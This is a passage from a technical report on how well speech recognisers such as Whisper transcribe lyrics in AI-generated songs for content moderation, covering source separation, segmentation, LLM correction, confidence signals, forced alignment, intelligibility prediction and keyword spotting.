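Raising the sensitivity catches more violating tracks but leaves reviewers with almost the same number of false alarms. To reduce that number, the service has to lower the false positive rate, and invented text in the transcripts makes that harder. If hallucinated lines caused a false flag on just 0.5% of acceptable tracks, they would add about 450 false alarms a day, five times the number of tracks that break the rules.

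An evaluator who used the same check to measure how often a generator produces harmful songs would also overestimate the rate. The check flags about 1,870 of the 90,000 tracks, or 2.1%, about 20 times the true rate of 0.1%. The evaluator would have to correct for the check's errors before reporting a figure.

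## How far can better processing repair a transcript?

Transcribing the original vocal stem instead of the full mix and cutting the songs at better places together lowered Whisper large-v2's word error rate (WER) on the English songs in MUSDB-ALT from 25.8% to 15.0%, without retraining. Anyone can improve the cuts, but usually only the maker of a song has its vocal stem.

The figures come from *Exploiting Music Source Separation for Automatic Lyrics Transcription with Whisper*, in which Syed and colleagues transcribed whole songs from two collections:

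| What Whisper transcribed | Jam-ALT, Whisper's own cuts | Jam-ALT, better cuts | MUSDB-ALT, Whisper's own cuts | MUSDB-ALT, better cuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full mix | 23.0% | 20.4% | 25.8% | 22.7% |
| Separated vocals | 22.9% | 20.7% | 21.9% | 20.1% |
| Original vocal stem | – | – | 17.5% | 15.0% |

The MUSDB-ALT scores for separated vocals are probably too good, because the separation software had trained on those same songs.

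### The generator's own vocals

Whether a company can get a vocal stem from its own generator depends on how the generator works. The open generator in *HeartMuLa* can't supply one, because it produces a single sequence of audio tokens for the complete stereo mix. SongGen, one of the generators on Music Arena, has a mode that produces vocals and accompaniment as two tracks, and YuE, another open generator, also models them separately. Some commercial services let users download a "vocals" file, but it may only be an estimate, made by software that separates the vocals from the finished song.

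A service that has the real vocal stem can skip source separation and get a better transcript. It still has to check that the stem matches what listeners hear. If a user builds the song on an uploaded recording, any words in the upload may be missing from the generated vocal track. Whisper also left out about 60% of backing vocals even when it transcribed the real stem. Outside evaluators usually have only the finished song, so they need source separation.

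### Why separation sometimes makes things worse

A typical separator measures how much energy the song has at each pitch in each short slice of time. A neural network, trained on songs whose separate tracks are available, then estimates how much of that energy belongs to the voice, and the software turns that share back into sound. Other separators work directly on the sound wave, and some combine both methods.

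The vocal-separation network can only estimate the voice when a guitar is playing the same pitches, and its errors often sound unlike anything in a speech recogniser's training data.

In 2024, Cífka and colleagues found that separation usually made Whisper less accurate. They ran large-v2 on Jam-ALT with and without a separator called HTDemucs, and told it the language of each song:

| | Full mix | Separated vocals |
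|---|---|---|
| English | 39.7% | 35.6% |
| Spanish | 21.9% | 34.9% |
| German | 19.9% | 23.9% |
| French | 27.1% | 38.2% |
| All songs | 27.9% | 33.5% |

The newer large-v3 did even worse, going from 32.6% to 46.6%. Whisper skipped lyrics and wrote generic text even more often when given only the separated vocals. So separation seems to have caused complete failures more often, which can outweigh any improvement in recognizing individual words.

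Syed and colleagues' results on passages of up to 30 seconds fit this explanation. The weaker of their two separators raised WER on MUSDB-ALT from 23.6% to 24.0%. But long runs of hallucinated words accounted for 1.8 points of the WER with separation and only 0.1 points without it. Without those runs, separation would have lowered WER from 23.5% to 22.2%.

The choice of separator matters too. In *Enhancing Lyrics Transcription on Music Mixtures with Consistency Loss*, Huang, Sousa and colleagues (2025) tested large-v2 on songs in six languages. HTDemucs raised WER from 35.4% to 39.1%, while an internal separator from the company Music.AI lowered it to 31.9%, or 33.5% in another table of the paper. Several of the researchers work at Music.AI, and outsiders can't easily repeat the test because the separator is internal.

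A separator that is better for one purpose can be worse for another. *Low Resource Audio-to-Lyrics Alignment from Polyphonic Music Recordings* (Demirel, Ahlbäck and Dixon, 2021) compared an earlier version of Demucs with Spleeter, another separator. On 20 songs, the recogniser had a WER of 55.5% with Demucs and 44.5% with Spleeter, but Demucs was better for timing each word.

Something other than separation may explain part of the conflict between the 2024 and 2025 results. Cífka and colleagues measured a WER of 27.9% for large-v2 on the full Jam-ALT mixes, while Syed and colleagues measured 23.0% with the same model on the same songs, using a different implementation of Whisper. That gap is nearly as large as the increase in WER that separation caused in the 2024 results. An operator therefore has to test a separator on songs like its own, with the exact recogniser and settings its service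 will use.

### Cutting the song where the singing stops

To transcribe a whole song, Whisper predicts when the last line in each 30-second window ended and starts the next window there. If the predicted time is wrong, the cut can fall in the middle of a word, which may be what triggers some hallucinations. Syed and colleagues' alternative, RMS-VAD, uses separated vocals to choose the cuts (RMS, or root mean square, is a measure of loudness, and VAD stands for voice activity detection):

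1. Separate the vocals from the accompaniment.
2. Measure how loud the vocals are at each moment, as a fraction of their loudest moment in the song.
3. Count the voice as active above a tenth of that maximum, and treat quiet stretches of at least a second as gaps.
4. Use the gaps to divide the song into pieces of up to 30 seconds, and transcribe each piece.

Whisper can then transcribe either the separated vocals or the original mix. The two gave almost the same WER on Jam-ALT, so the improvement came from the cuts rather than from cleaner vocals. By transcribing the original mix, an operator can benefit from separation without passing its distortions to the recogniser. Long runs of hallucinated words also fell, from 1.09 to 0.12 words per 100 sung words on the full mixes in MUSDB-ALT.

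*SongTrans* found a similar benefit with a different recogniser. The recogniser's WER was 8.6% on vocals cut at silences and 10.8% on vocals that weren't, though it had been trained on vocals cut this way.

RMS-VAD requires a separation step for every song, which takes a lot of computing. It saves some time later because the pieces are independent, so a service can transcribe them in parallel.

For a safety check, a bigger concern is that RMS-VAD, like the detectors used on speech, may discard whispers. Its threshold is 20 decibels below the loudest moment, so a whispered line in a song with a shouted chorus might count as silence. A lower threshold would keep more whispers but also more leftover traces of instruments. Even with the better cuts, Whisper left out about two-thirds of the backing vocals on the full mixes.

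### Recognisers trained on singing

Training on singing can improve accuracy much more than separation or better cuts do, especially in languages that the original recogniser handles badly. It halved Whisper large-v3's error rate on Greek songs, to 27.2%. Frangiadaki and colleagues also trained smaller versions of Whisper:

| Version of Whisper | As released | After training on Greek singing |
|---|---|---|
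| Small | 92.3% | 36.7% |
| Medium | 65.1% | 30.3% |
| Large-v3 | 53.6% | 28.4% |

The trained small model was far more accurate than the untrained large one, which has about six times as many parameters. The training set was only about 15 hours of singing, so a service could feasibly do this for many languages if it can get correct lyrics. Training the large model on Greek speech first further lowered its error rate from 28.4% to 27.2%. Varying the training data by remixing vocals with accompaniment or adding echo made the results worse.

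*Towards Robust Speech Recognition for Jamaican Patois Music Transcription* (2025) reports that recognisers trained on songs in Patois transcribe such songs more accurately than standard Whisper. The researchers expect this to improve an earlier moderation system that transcribes Jamaican music with Whisper and uses a language model to find lewd lyrics and suggest clean replacements.

A transcription model's training data can leave out the songs that are hardest to transcribe. To train HeartTranscriptor, *HeartMuLa* kept English and Chinese songs only if Whisper's transcript of the vocals had an error rate below 70% against the supplied lyrics. This filter removes songs paired with the wrong lyrics, but also songs that Whisper could barely transcribe, such as some with screaming or dense choirs.

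Developers can also train a recogniser to ignore the accompaniment, so that it doesn't need a separator in use. Huang and colleagues gave Whisper's encoder each training passage twice, once as a full mix and once as separated vocals, and penalised it when the two outputs differed:

total loss = (text error on vocals + text error on mix) / 2 + w × (difference between the encoder's outputs)

Training lowers the total loss, and *w* sets how much the difference counts. The table shows the WER over all six languages for the best version and its main rivals:

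| Training | WER on full mix | WER on separated vocals |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.4% | 33.5% |
| Separated vocals only | 32.9% | 29.7% |
| Vocals and mix, no penalty | 33.8% | 32.7% |
| Vocals and mix, with penalty | 32.4% | 32.5% |

As intended, the penalty made the model about as accurate on the mix as on the vocals. But the model was only half a point better on full mixes than one trained on vocals alone, and it was worse on Italian and Portuguese, which together made up less than 5% of the training data. The lowest error rate came from training on separated vocals and running the separator on every song, so a service with enough computing power should still use both.

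### Transcribing several voices

Some commercial software can mark backing vocals in a transcript, but not reliably. AudioShake's system puts them in parentheses, as published lyrics do, while Whisper doesn't mark them. When Cífka and colleagues compared AudioShake's parentheses with those in the correct lyrics, the system had an F1 score of 0.29 across four languages and 0.38 in English.

A more thorough method would separate the voices and transcribe each one. *UNMIXX* (2026) describes software that separates two singing voices, trained on about 400 hours of solo singing. In one of its two test sets, the voices sing the same words together, and nearly always belong to one singer recorded twice. Separating them would add little to a safety check because both transcripts would have the same text. The other test set includes voices with different words or timing, where one voice could hide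 words that matter to the check.

*Singer-Informed Vocal Source Separation for Multi-Singer Music Mixtures* (2026) uses a sample of a singer's voice to extract that singer from a duet. For a generated song, the sample would probably have to come from a passage where the voice sings alone, and a choir that sings only behind the lead has no such passage.

Both methods only separate voices, so a service would still have to add a recogniser and measure how many backing words it recovers. The service would also have to transcribe every voice, which doubles the transcription work for a duet.

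### Letting a language model choose between transcripts

Some transcription errors are so predictable that software can use a list to find and delete them. Barański and colleagues collected phrases that Whisper often writes when nobody is speaking, and removed them whenever they appeared in a transcript. They kept ordinary phrases such as "thank you" off the list because people do say them. The method takes almost no computation, but it can only remove phrases that recur, so it would miss a one-off invented threat.

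A language model can work on the whole transcript. Because Whisper gives different results on different runs, Zhuo, Yuan and Pan (2023), in *LyricWhiz*, transcribed each song three to five times and asked GPT-4 to explain which version seemed closest to the true lyrics, choose it and copy it out. They also started each run with the prompt "lyrics:" to discourage Whisper from writing website credits or descriptions of the music.

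On Jamendo, a set of whole songs, the full method had a WER of 24.3%. The WER was 28.2% without GPT-4 and 33.2% without the prompt, so the one-word prompt reduced errors more than GPT-4 did. How much such prompts help may depend on the set-up, since Huang and colleagues found no consistent improvement from them.

LyricWhiz needs several runs of Whisper and a call to a large language model for every song. RMS-VAD, which cuts the audio at better points, is nearly as accurate with one run of Whisper. On the English songs in Jam-ALT, Syed and colleagues report a word error rate of 23.7% for LyricWhiz and 24.7% for RMS-VAD.

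To test GPT-4's judgement, Zhuo and colleagues added the true lyrics to the transcripts it could choose from, and GPT-4 picked the true lyrics 72.7% of the time. The other transcripts in that test were already about 92% correct, so the differences were small, but even a one-word difference can determine whether a transcript shows a broken rule.

Choosing between transcripts is safer than rewriting them, because the words in the result at least came from a recogniser that processed the audio. But if only one of five Whisper runs contains a slur, GPT-4 may choose one of the other four. A safety check can avoid missing the slur by running the text filter on all five transcripts, though this will also flag more words that aren't in the audio. GPT-4 could also answer "None" if every version was nonsense. A service has to treat that song as unchecked, because an empty transcript would pass any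 text filter.

### Does a corrector remove the words that matter?

When a language model rewrites a transcript without the audio, it can only judge which words are likely. Kudryavtsev, Borodin and colleagues (2026), in *Text-Only LLM Correctors Break Correct Transcripts*, measured how often this damages a transcript that was already perfect. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash to correct its own transcripts and those of separate speech recognisers, both with and without the recording. The table shows the share of perfect transcripts that came back with at least one error:

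| Speech | Own transcript, text only | Own transcript, with audio | Other recogniser, text only | Other recogniser, with audio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic Russian | 31.9% | 2.6% | 18.1% | 2.6% |
| Russian audiobooks | 16.3% | 1.0% | 4.0% | 3.0% |
| English medical dictation | 12.8% | 2.3% | 13.8% | 6.9% |

Some of these errors are only spelling changes, and the instructions differed as well as the audio. But the text-only instructions were more cautious, so the difference in instructions probably doesn't explain the extra damage.

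Without the audio, Gemini changed the correct phrase "loss of hair" to "loss of hearing". In another case, the speaker said "oxiconazole", a treatment for fungal infections, and the recogniser wrote the non-word "oxyconosol". Gemini changed this to "oxycontin", an opioid. A filter that looks for drug references would have ignored the non-word but might flag "oxycontin".

A language model that corrects transcripts can remove rare words as well as restore them. When Gemini corrected its own transcripts of the synthetic Russian speech using only the text, the share of specialist terms that survived fell from 69.0% to 66.1%. When it corrected another recogniser's transcripts, the share rose from 65.5% to 67.5%, presumably because Gemini's vocabulary included terms that the recogniser's lacked.

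A corrector can make a transcript worse even when it has the audio. GPT Audio, an OpenAI model, had the recordings but raised the word error rate by more than eight points on two of the three sets. Voxtral, an open model, rarely changed its own transcripts when it worked without the audio, so it did little good or harm in that condition.

*Fewer Hallucinations, More Verification* (2025) describes a method that accepts a correction only if it passes two checks, and otherwise keeps the original transcript. When simply asked to correct the text, language models sometimes returned nothing, repeated a word over and over or fixed the speaker's grammar. The checks guard against such failures, but a model could still replace a slur and leave a fluent sentence that looks like a good correction.

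Ramesh and colleagues tried to use this kind of replacement to correct transcripts of children's videos, by having language models guess the innocent word behind an offensive one. They had only modest success, partly because many of the sentences were too garbled to give much context. Lyrics are often just as fragmentary. The method is also risky for moderation, because a model that relies on context alone to correct a misheard "bitch" to "beach" could make the same change when the singer really sang "bitch".

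Kudryavtsev and colleagues didn't test lyrics or offensive words, so their results don't show how often a corrector would remove a slur from a song. A corrector could remove slurs more often than technical terms, because developers train language models to avoid slurs. Content filters can also make it difficult to put transcripts containing hateful words directly into language models, according to *LLMs-Integrated Automatic Hate Speech Recognition Using Controllable Text Generation Models* (2026), which describes a recogniser that masks these words.

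Transcription companies also remove offensive words on purpose, for customers who want clean captions. Deepgram's optional profanity filter used to replace swear words with similar-sounding words, according to *Enhanced Profanity Filtering System* (2024), so a safety check would have had no sign that anything was missing. The filter now uses asterisks, and Deepgram has extended it to recognisers that handle several languages (*Profanity Filtering Now Supported for All Multilingual Models*, 2026).

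DeepL masks profanity with asterisks in all transcripts from its voice product, and customers can't turn this off. The masking sometimes covers neighbouring words too, particularly in Japanese, Chinese and Thai, and it hides innocent words that the software wrongly transcribed as offensive ones. A moderator can use the asterisks to find where to listen, but a text filter can't use them to tell a slur from a mild swear word. A service that buys transcription therefore needs a provider that can return the unmasked words, and it should run its filter on that text as well as on any corrected version.

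## How can a filter tell that a transcript should not be trusted?

A filter can tolerate some bad transcripts if it can detect them and send the songs to a slower check. Four signals can help, though each misses some kinds of error: the recogniser's probabilities for the words it outputs, agreement with a second recogniser, a comparison with the intended text, and a prediction of how well people would understand the singing.

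### The recogniser's own confidence

Whisper assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text and uses these probabilities to choose one. After transcribing each stretch of audio, it checks the result using three numbers: the average log-probability of the chosen pieces, the probability that nobody was speaking, and how much the text shrinks under compression, which reveals repetition. If these numbers suggest a poor transcript, it transcribes the stretch again with more randomness.

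*From Text Metrics to Model Internals* (Jasiński, Barański and colleagues, 2026) tested whether these numbers reveal hallucinated text. Annotators had marked 858 of 3,611 Whisper large-v3 transcripts of recordings from company earnings calls as hallucinated. A classifier trained on the three numbers had an F1 score of only 0.24, which is lower than the score from flagging every transcript.

*Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (2026) reports that hallucinated text often has a high average probability and an unexpectedly low no-speech probability, so it passes both tests. The high average probability makes sense for stock phrases, because once Whisper has written "thanks for", the word "watching" is very likely whatever the audio contains.

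Whisper's internal activity is a better sign of hallucination than the scores it outputs. Jasiński and colleagues trained a detector on the activity of Whisper's decoder during each transcription. The detector found 67% of the hallucinated transcripts, and 58% of the transcripts it flagged were hallucinated. An operator can use this method only with a model it runs itself, because commercial transcription services normally return just the text and perhaps some scores. The detector would also need retraining and testing on songs.

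The transcription model's confidence works better for catching ordinary misheard words. *Pisets* (Bondarenko, Grebenkin and colleagues, 2026) ran Whisper large-v3 on seven Russian lectures and marked the words with the lowest probabilities. Marking about 5% of the words caught 35% of the wrong ones. A filter could also check the model's next most likely words in those places and treat a song as doubtful if one of them is a slur.

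But a missing word has no probability, so this method can't mark it. Bondarenko and colleagues left missing words out of their 35% figure for that reason. This is a serious gap for songs, because more than half of Whisper's errors on the full mixes in MUSDB-ALT were missing words.

### Agreement between recognisers

A service can also run two recognisers and look for differences between their transcripts. Bondarenko and colleagues compared Whisper with a smaller recogniser, and with a second run of Whisper on audio slowed down by a third. Their software lines up the two transcripts and merges trivial differences, such as "no thing" and "nothing". In a small test on seven lectures, neither comparison was reliably better at finding errors than Whisper's own word probabilities.

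One optional step in the method would be risky for moderation. To reduce the number of differences, the software can keep only those where a language model rates the second recogniser's version as more likely. Like a text-only corrector, the language model could rate a correctly transcribed slur as unlikely, and the software would then discard the only sign of the error.

Transcripts of the same song from two different systems would nearly always differ somewhere, since even the two best systems in the Qwen team's whole-song test would make roughly 37 and 44 errors in a 300-word song. It is more useful to run the text filter on both transcripts and treat the song as doubtful if only one of them breaks the rules.

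Agreement is also weak evidence when both recognisers tend to make the same mistake. Whisper left out 68% of the backing words in full mixes. Suppose a second recogniser does the same:

| Backing word | If the misses are independent | If both miss the same words |
|---|---|---|
| Both recognisers write it | 10% | 32% |
| Only one writes it | 44% | 0% |
| Neither writes it | 46% | 68% |

Comparing the transcripts can reveal a problem only in the middle row. The right-hand column is probably closer to the truth, because any recogniser trained mainly on speech has difficulty transcribing a quiet voice behind a louder one. Two transcripts could then match exactly even though both omit the line that breaks the rules.

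Recognisers also share a tendency to invent text, as the tests on noise in *Whisper-Aware LLM* showed. A filter can detect invented text when two recognisers write different sentences during a guitar solo, but if both write "thank you", which is common in captions, their agreement looks like confirmation that the transcript is correct.

### Checking the sound against the intended text

A service that has the lyrics can check whether the voice is singing those particular words, which is easier than transcribing the singing without them. The check usually starts with *forced alignment*, which finds when each known word occurs.

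Stoller, Durand and Ewert (2019), in *End-to-End Lyrics Alignment for Polyphonic Music*, show how this works for songs with accompaniment. Their model cuts the audio into about 20 slices per second. For each slice, it estimates the probability of every letter, and of a "blank" for moments when no new letter begins. An alignment assigns one letter or blank to each slice so that, in order, they spell the lyrics. The program then picks the alignment with the largest product

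p₁ × p₂ × … × p_T

where p₁ is the probability of the symbol assigned to the first slice, and T is the number of slices.

With the lyrics, the model estimated when each word started with an average error of 0.35 seconds on a set of pop songs and 0.82 seconds on 20 songs from nine genres. When it transcribed these songs without the lyrics, its word error rate (WER) was between 71% and 84%. Current recognisers are far better, but the contrast shows how much easier it is to locate known words than to recognise unknown ones.

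Forced alignment has the weakness that it always returns an answer. The program searches only alignments that contain the whole text, so it will find places for the lyrics of a completely different song. Stoller and colleagues add a tiny amount of random noise to the probabilities so that the program can place a letter even when its probability is zero throughout the recording. Newer aligners also give a time for every word they receive. The aligner in the *Qwen3-ASR Technical Report* is accurate to about 0.03 seconds on speech with hand-marked times, but its developers list it for speech only, not songs.

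So the service also needs a score for how well the text fits. The probability of the alignment isn't enough, because loud drums lower it even when the singer gets every word right. A better score compares the intended text with the best transcript the recogniser can produce when it is free to write anything:

score = log P(audio | intended text) − log P(audio | best free transcript)

P(audio | text) is the probability of this sound if the voice sang that text. Drums lower both terms, so much of their effect cancels. The score is close to zero if the intended text fits the sound about as well as any other text, and clearly negative if another text fits much better.

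Many recognisers calculate the reverse, P(text | audio). Bayes' rule converts one into the other:

log P(audio | text) = log P(text | audio) − log P(text) + log P(audio)

P(text) is how likely the words are without considering the recording, and a language model can estimate it. P(audio) is the same for both texts, so it cancels out in the subtraction.

For a small example with invented numbers, suppose the lyrics contain "I would never hurt you". Treat the line as a handful of slices, each belonging to one word or to the accompaniment. Any slice that both texts explain equally well cancels out, so only one slice matters in each case:

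| What the singers did | Probability of the slice under the intended text | Probability under the free transcript | Score (natural log) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sang the line as written | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Left out "never" | 0.001 | 0.8 | −6.7 |
| Added a loud, clear slur | 0.05 | 0.8 | −2.8 |
| Added a quiet slur in the backing vocals | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |

When the singer leaves out "never", the aligner still has to match the word to some part of the audio. It uses a slice from the end of "would", which sounds nothing like "never", so the score drops sharply. When a backing singer adds a quiet slur, the slur is missing from the intended text, and also from the free transcript because the recogniser didn't catch it. That part of the audio counts as accompaniment under both texts, so the score is exactly the same as for a perfect performance.

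The method therefore tests whether the voice sang the intended words, but it can miss words that someone added. In this example, even the loud slur lowers the score less than the missing "never" does. An aligner has to tolerate long passages without lyrics because songs have solos, and the more tolerant it is, the less an added line lowers the score.

The service should also score each word or line separately. If every word in a 300-word song scores −0.1 because it fits slightly worse than the best alternative, the total is −30. That is much lower than the −6.7 for one missing "never", even though nothing is wrong with the song.

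If the score shows that the voice sang the lyrics, the text filter can use the lyric sheet for those words instead of an error-prone transcript. It still has to check any extra words in the free transcript. A service can't do this for songs without an intended text, such as those from generators that create lyrics and audio together.

The closest test of such a score gave weak results. Jasiński and colleagues aligned Whisper's transcripts with the earnings calls and used the aligner's confidence to look for hallucinated text. Given one transcript with hallucinations and one without, this confidence would rank them correctly about 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. However, the researchers didn't subtract the score of a free transcript, and they were checking a recogniser's output rather than a known script.

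### Predicting how well people would understand the words

If people can't make out the words in a song, a recogniser probably can't either, so a filter could use a prediction of intelligibility to flag transcripts that may be unreliable. The 2026 Cadenza challenge was a competition to make such predictions, though its purpose was to improve music for people with hearing loss, not to moderate it.

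Roa-Dabike, Cox and colleagues (2026) describe the data in *The Cadenza lyric intelligibility prediction (CLIP) dataset*. They took 3,700 excerpts of five to ten words from 1,452 little-known English songs and made two more versions of each, one simulating mild hearing loss and the other moderate. 111 native English speakers who reported normal hearing each listened to 100 clips. They heard each clip twice and typed the words they understood. The score for a clip is the share of its words that the listener got right.

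In the training data, listeners got no words right in 2,849 of 8,802 clips (32%) and every word right in 1,398 (16%). Simulated hearing loss, which affected two-thirds of the clips, accounts for part of the errors. But in 34 excerpts, even the people who prepared the correct lyrics couldn't make out every word, although they had good headphones, separated vocals and unlimited replays.

Roa-Dabike, Barker and colleagues (2026) report in *Overview of the ICASSP 2026 Cadenza Challenge* that 22 teams entered 27 systems in the competition. The organisers ranked the systems by root mean square error in percentage points, a measure that counts large errors more heavily than small ones.

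| System | Had the correct lyrics? | Error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Best entry | yes | 26.44 |
| Multi-encoder system | yes | 26.54 |
| LIWhiz | no | 27.07 |
| Whisper baseline | yes | 29.08 |
| Multi-encoder system | no | 29.68 |
| STOI baseline | no | 34.89 |

*LIWhiz* (Shekar and López-Espejo, 2025) feeds Whisper's internal activity, rather than its transcript, into a small network that predicts the listener's score. Its error is 22.4% lower than that of the STOI baseline, but that baseline is weak and adapts a measure designed for speech. LIWhiz's error is only 7% lower than that of the Whisper baseline, which counts how many of the correct words Whisper transcribed, though LIWhiz doesn't use the lyrics.

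*A Unified Multi-Encoder Framework for Music Lyric Intelligibility Assessment* (Yang, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes the multi-encoder system, which combines Whisper with a second speech model, a music model and a text model. Whisper contributed the most. Removing it from the version that uses the lyrics raised the error from 26.54 to 30.68 points. A service that has the intended text could use this more accurate version, but an outside evaluator often couldn't.

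An error of 27 points is large on a scale from 0 to 100. One entry whose predictions had almost no relation to the listeners' scores had an error of 36. Some of the error comes from the data, because only one person heard each clip and another might have understood more. Still, no current system can reliably predict from one short clip whether a listener would understand half the words or nearly all of them. The predictions can help people choose which songs to check first, but they are too rough to use for deciding whether a song is safe.

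The competition is also less useful for moderation because the people who prepared the lyrics flagged obscene ones for removal, and the songs weren't AI-generated. The organisers planned a second round with AI-generated songs. Cadenza Challenge's *Baseline for the Second Cadenza Lyric Intelligibility Prediction (CLIP2) challenge* is a starting model for that round, released without accuracy figures. It scores the left and right channels of a stereo recording separately and keeps the higher score.

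### Do words that nobody can follow still matter?

One argument for letting through a song that nobody can understand is that a slur no listener can make out seems to do little harm. Some styles, such as death metal, are also deliberately hard to follow.

But the Cadenza listeners heard unfamiliar songs twice and had to work out the words by ear. A fan may play a song fifty times, and can get the words from the title, a caption or a posted lyric sheet. Even the people who prepared Cadenza's correct lyrics looked up published versions of ambiguous lines where these existed. A song called "Burn it down" with a screamed chorus could therefore be clear enough to everyone in the forum where its maker posts it.

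The Cadenza scores don't show how much a title or caption would help, because the test didn't provide either. An experiment could play the same unclear songs to two groups, show only one group the lyrics, and ask both what they heard. Until someone measures this, low intelligibility is a reason to look more closely at the title, caption and intended text rather than skip the check.

### Acting on doubt

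Warner Bros. Discovery's captioning system, described in *CAST*, is a working example of software that responds to signs of a bad transcript. It has been in production since late August 2026. In a test on 100 television programmes, these were some of its responses:

| Sign of trouble | Response | How often |
|---|---|---|
| The speech detector finds no speech | Try up to three less strict settings, then ask Gemini whether the clip contains a word | 22,384 clips reached Gemini |
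| A small model is unsure of the language | Ask a larger model, then Gemini | 636 of 9,842 decisions |
| A phrase repeats at least six times in a row | Transcribe again, then try splitting the audio | 55 of 9,001 segments |
| The last word seems to fill over 30% of a segment | Transcribe again with silence added at the end | not reported |
| A word in a song is unintelligible | Write "[?]" instead of guessing | not reported |

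A second attempt fixed 37 of the 55 repeating segments. If splitting the audio also fails, CAST keeps the original transcript, so a failed repair never deletes words.

Compared with the company's previous system, CAST reduced WER from 6.99% to 5.36% and missing words from 28.8 to 19.1 per 1,000. The test had no runs with individual stages switched off, so it doesn't show which stages helped. The company had too few observations from live use to report results.

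CAST averaged 27.4 minutes of computing per hour of audio on a single graphics card. If songs took the same time, checking 90,000 three-minute tracks a day would require about 86 such cards running continuously, plus the calls to Gemini. Staff time is scarcer than computing, since professional captioners still needed 3.7 hours to correct the transcript of one hour of television. A music service could therefore have people check only a small share of its songs.

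Some of CAST's choices would be unsafe in a moderation filter. It captions only English, so it discards speech that it identifies as another language. Gemini's decisions about the clips without detected speech also varied, changing on about 2% of clips across five repeated runs on two programmes. Adding a second speech detector made the results stable, but a stricter test can also discard a whisper.

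Marking a word as "[?]" helps only if the text filter treats the mark as a warning. In "I'm going to [?] you tonight", the missing word could be "hold" or "kill". A filter that ignores the mark will pass the line. A better one would send those few seconds of audio to another recogniser, then to a person if the two transcripts differ.

A song generator, unlike a broadcaster, can generate the audio again to try to get clearer singing. But if the service releases the first version that passes, retrying can make a harmful song more likely to get out. Suppose a check flags a harmful song as unintelligible 80% of the time and otherwise lets it through. The song gets out 20% of the time with one attempt, and 1 − 0.8³ = 49% of the time with up to three independent attempts. The service can reduce this risk by running the text filter on the transcripts of all the versions, since a word that is unclear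 in one version may be clear in another.

The remaining option is to withhold the song. Withholding every doubtful song would affect some users much more than others, particularly those who make extreme metal or choral music, or who sing in languages that recognisers handle badly. A service can reduce this harm by limiting how widely a doubtful song is shared. Suno already makes new songs available only by link at first, so it could let a user keep a doubtful song but leave it out of public playlists until a person has listened to it.

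## Can harmful words and delivery be recognised without a transcript?

Software can search a song for particular words without transcribing the rest, and it can label some kinds of harmful speech directly from the sound. It can also recognise copies of songs that somebody has already judged harmful. But the evidence for labelling harm directly from the sound comes almost entirely from speech, and nobody seems to have tested a current classifier of this kind on harmful songs.

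### Searching for particular words

A recogniser normally outputs its best guess for each word and discards the alternatives. *Keyword spotting* uses those alternatives by scoring how well each word on a fixed list fits any part of the audio.

Vaglio, Hennequin and colleagues (2020), in *Audio-based Detection of Explicit Content in Music*, used this method to build what they describe as the first detector of explicit songs that needs only the audio. It works in five steps:

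1. Separate the vocals from the accompaniment.
2. Cut the vocals into pieces of equal length and measure the energy at each pitch over time.
3. Estimate the probability of every letter at each moment, using a neural network trained on more than 4,000 songs.
4. Use those probabilities to score each piece for every word on the list. The researchers generated a list of 128 words automatically from 48,500 songs, half of them explicit.
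5. Give the word scores to a small classifier, which labels the song as explicit or not.

In one example, the singer's words are "to see we're over and i hate when", and the network's best transcript is "e se where over and i hae we". A text filter looking for "hate" would find nothing. Suppose the network gave "h", "a" and "e" a probability of 0.9 each, but where the "t" was sung, it gave 0.5 to "no letter" and 0.4 to "t". The transcript leaves out the "t" because "no letter" is more probable, but the keyword score for "hate" is still 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.29, far higher than for a word that sounds nothing like it.

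The network made about 47 errors per 100 characters, so its transcripts were close to useless. Even so, for three-quarters of the keywords, the spotter ranked an example containing the word above one without it more than 81% of the time.

The full system had an F1 score of 67% for explicit songs, according to Deezer (2020), where some of the researchers worked. Half of the 5,200 songs in the final dataset were explicit, and a detector that flagged every song in such a set would also have an F1 score of 67%.

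In *Detecting explicit content in songs*, Deezer also tested a detector that had the written lyrics and flagged any song containing a listed word. It scored only 73%, so finding every word perfectly in the audio would have gained about six points. The other errors must come from the word list or the labels. A song without an explicit tag may be one that nobody assessed. Deezer concluded that the audio system wasn't fit for fully automatic tagging, but suggested using it to show human annotators which seconds to listen to.

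These results are now mainly of historical interest, because current recognisers are far better than the 2020 network and should give a keyword spotter better probabilities. But nobody seems to have published a repeat of the experiment using a current recogniser. Kruspe suggests that research on keyword spotting in singing slowed because people expected full transcription to make it unnecessary. Recent detectors of explicit songs, such as *SAFE*, mostly work on written lyrics.

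Keyword spotting is useful for moderation because an operator can add a new slur to the list without retraining the model, and spelling tricks don't affect it. *Time to Stop the Music* (2026), a report by the US think tank FDD on terrorist material on the streaming service SoundCloud, found that searching for "Hamas" produced almost nothing, while "7amas", which sounds the same when sung, produced numerous songs.

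False alarms are a bigger problem, because each extra word adds another chance of a mistake. If each of 128 words had an independent 0.1% chance of a false match in a given song, about 12% of acceptable songs (1 − 0.999¹²⁸) would contain at least one false match. The final classifier can reduce false alarms by requiring stronger evidence. No word list can detect a threat such as "I know where you live", because each word in the threat is harmless on its own.

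### Labelling the sound directly

A direct audio classifier usually has two parts. The larger one, the *encoder*, is a neural network that turns the recording into a sequence of vectors, lists of numbers that describe the sound at each moment. Its developers have already trained it on a lot of audio, often to transcribe speech, so the vectors contain information about both the words and the voice. The smaller part combines the vectors and outputs a probability for each label, such as "threat".

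VoiceSHIELD-Small, the fast classifier that Ranjan and colleagues built to protect voice assistants, is a simple example. Its encoder, taken from a small version of Whisper, turns 30 seconds of audio into 1,500 vectors. The model averages them,

h = (e₁ + e₂ + … + e₁₅₀₀) / 1,500

and a small network labels the average, h, as safe or malicious. The researchers trained only that network, which has about 130,000 of the model's 89 million parameters. *AudioGuard*, a system that also checks a transcript, has a similar light classifier (*AudioGuard*, 2026) for its sound check.

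Averaging works well for content that continues through much of the recording, but it can dilute a single word. A half-second slur occupies 25 of the 1,500 vectors, or under 2%. The slur also has some effect on nearby vectors, because each vector reflects the sounds around it.

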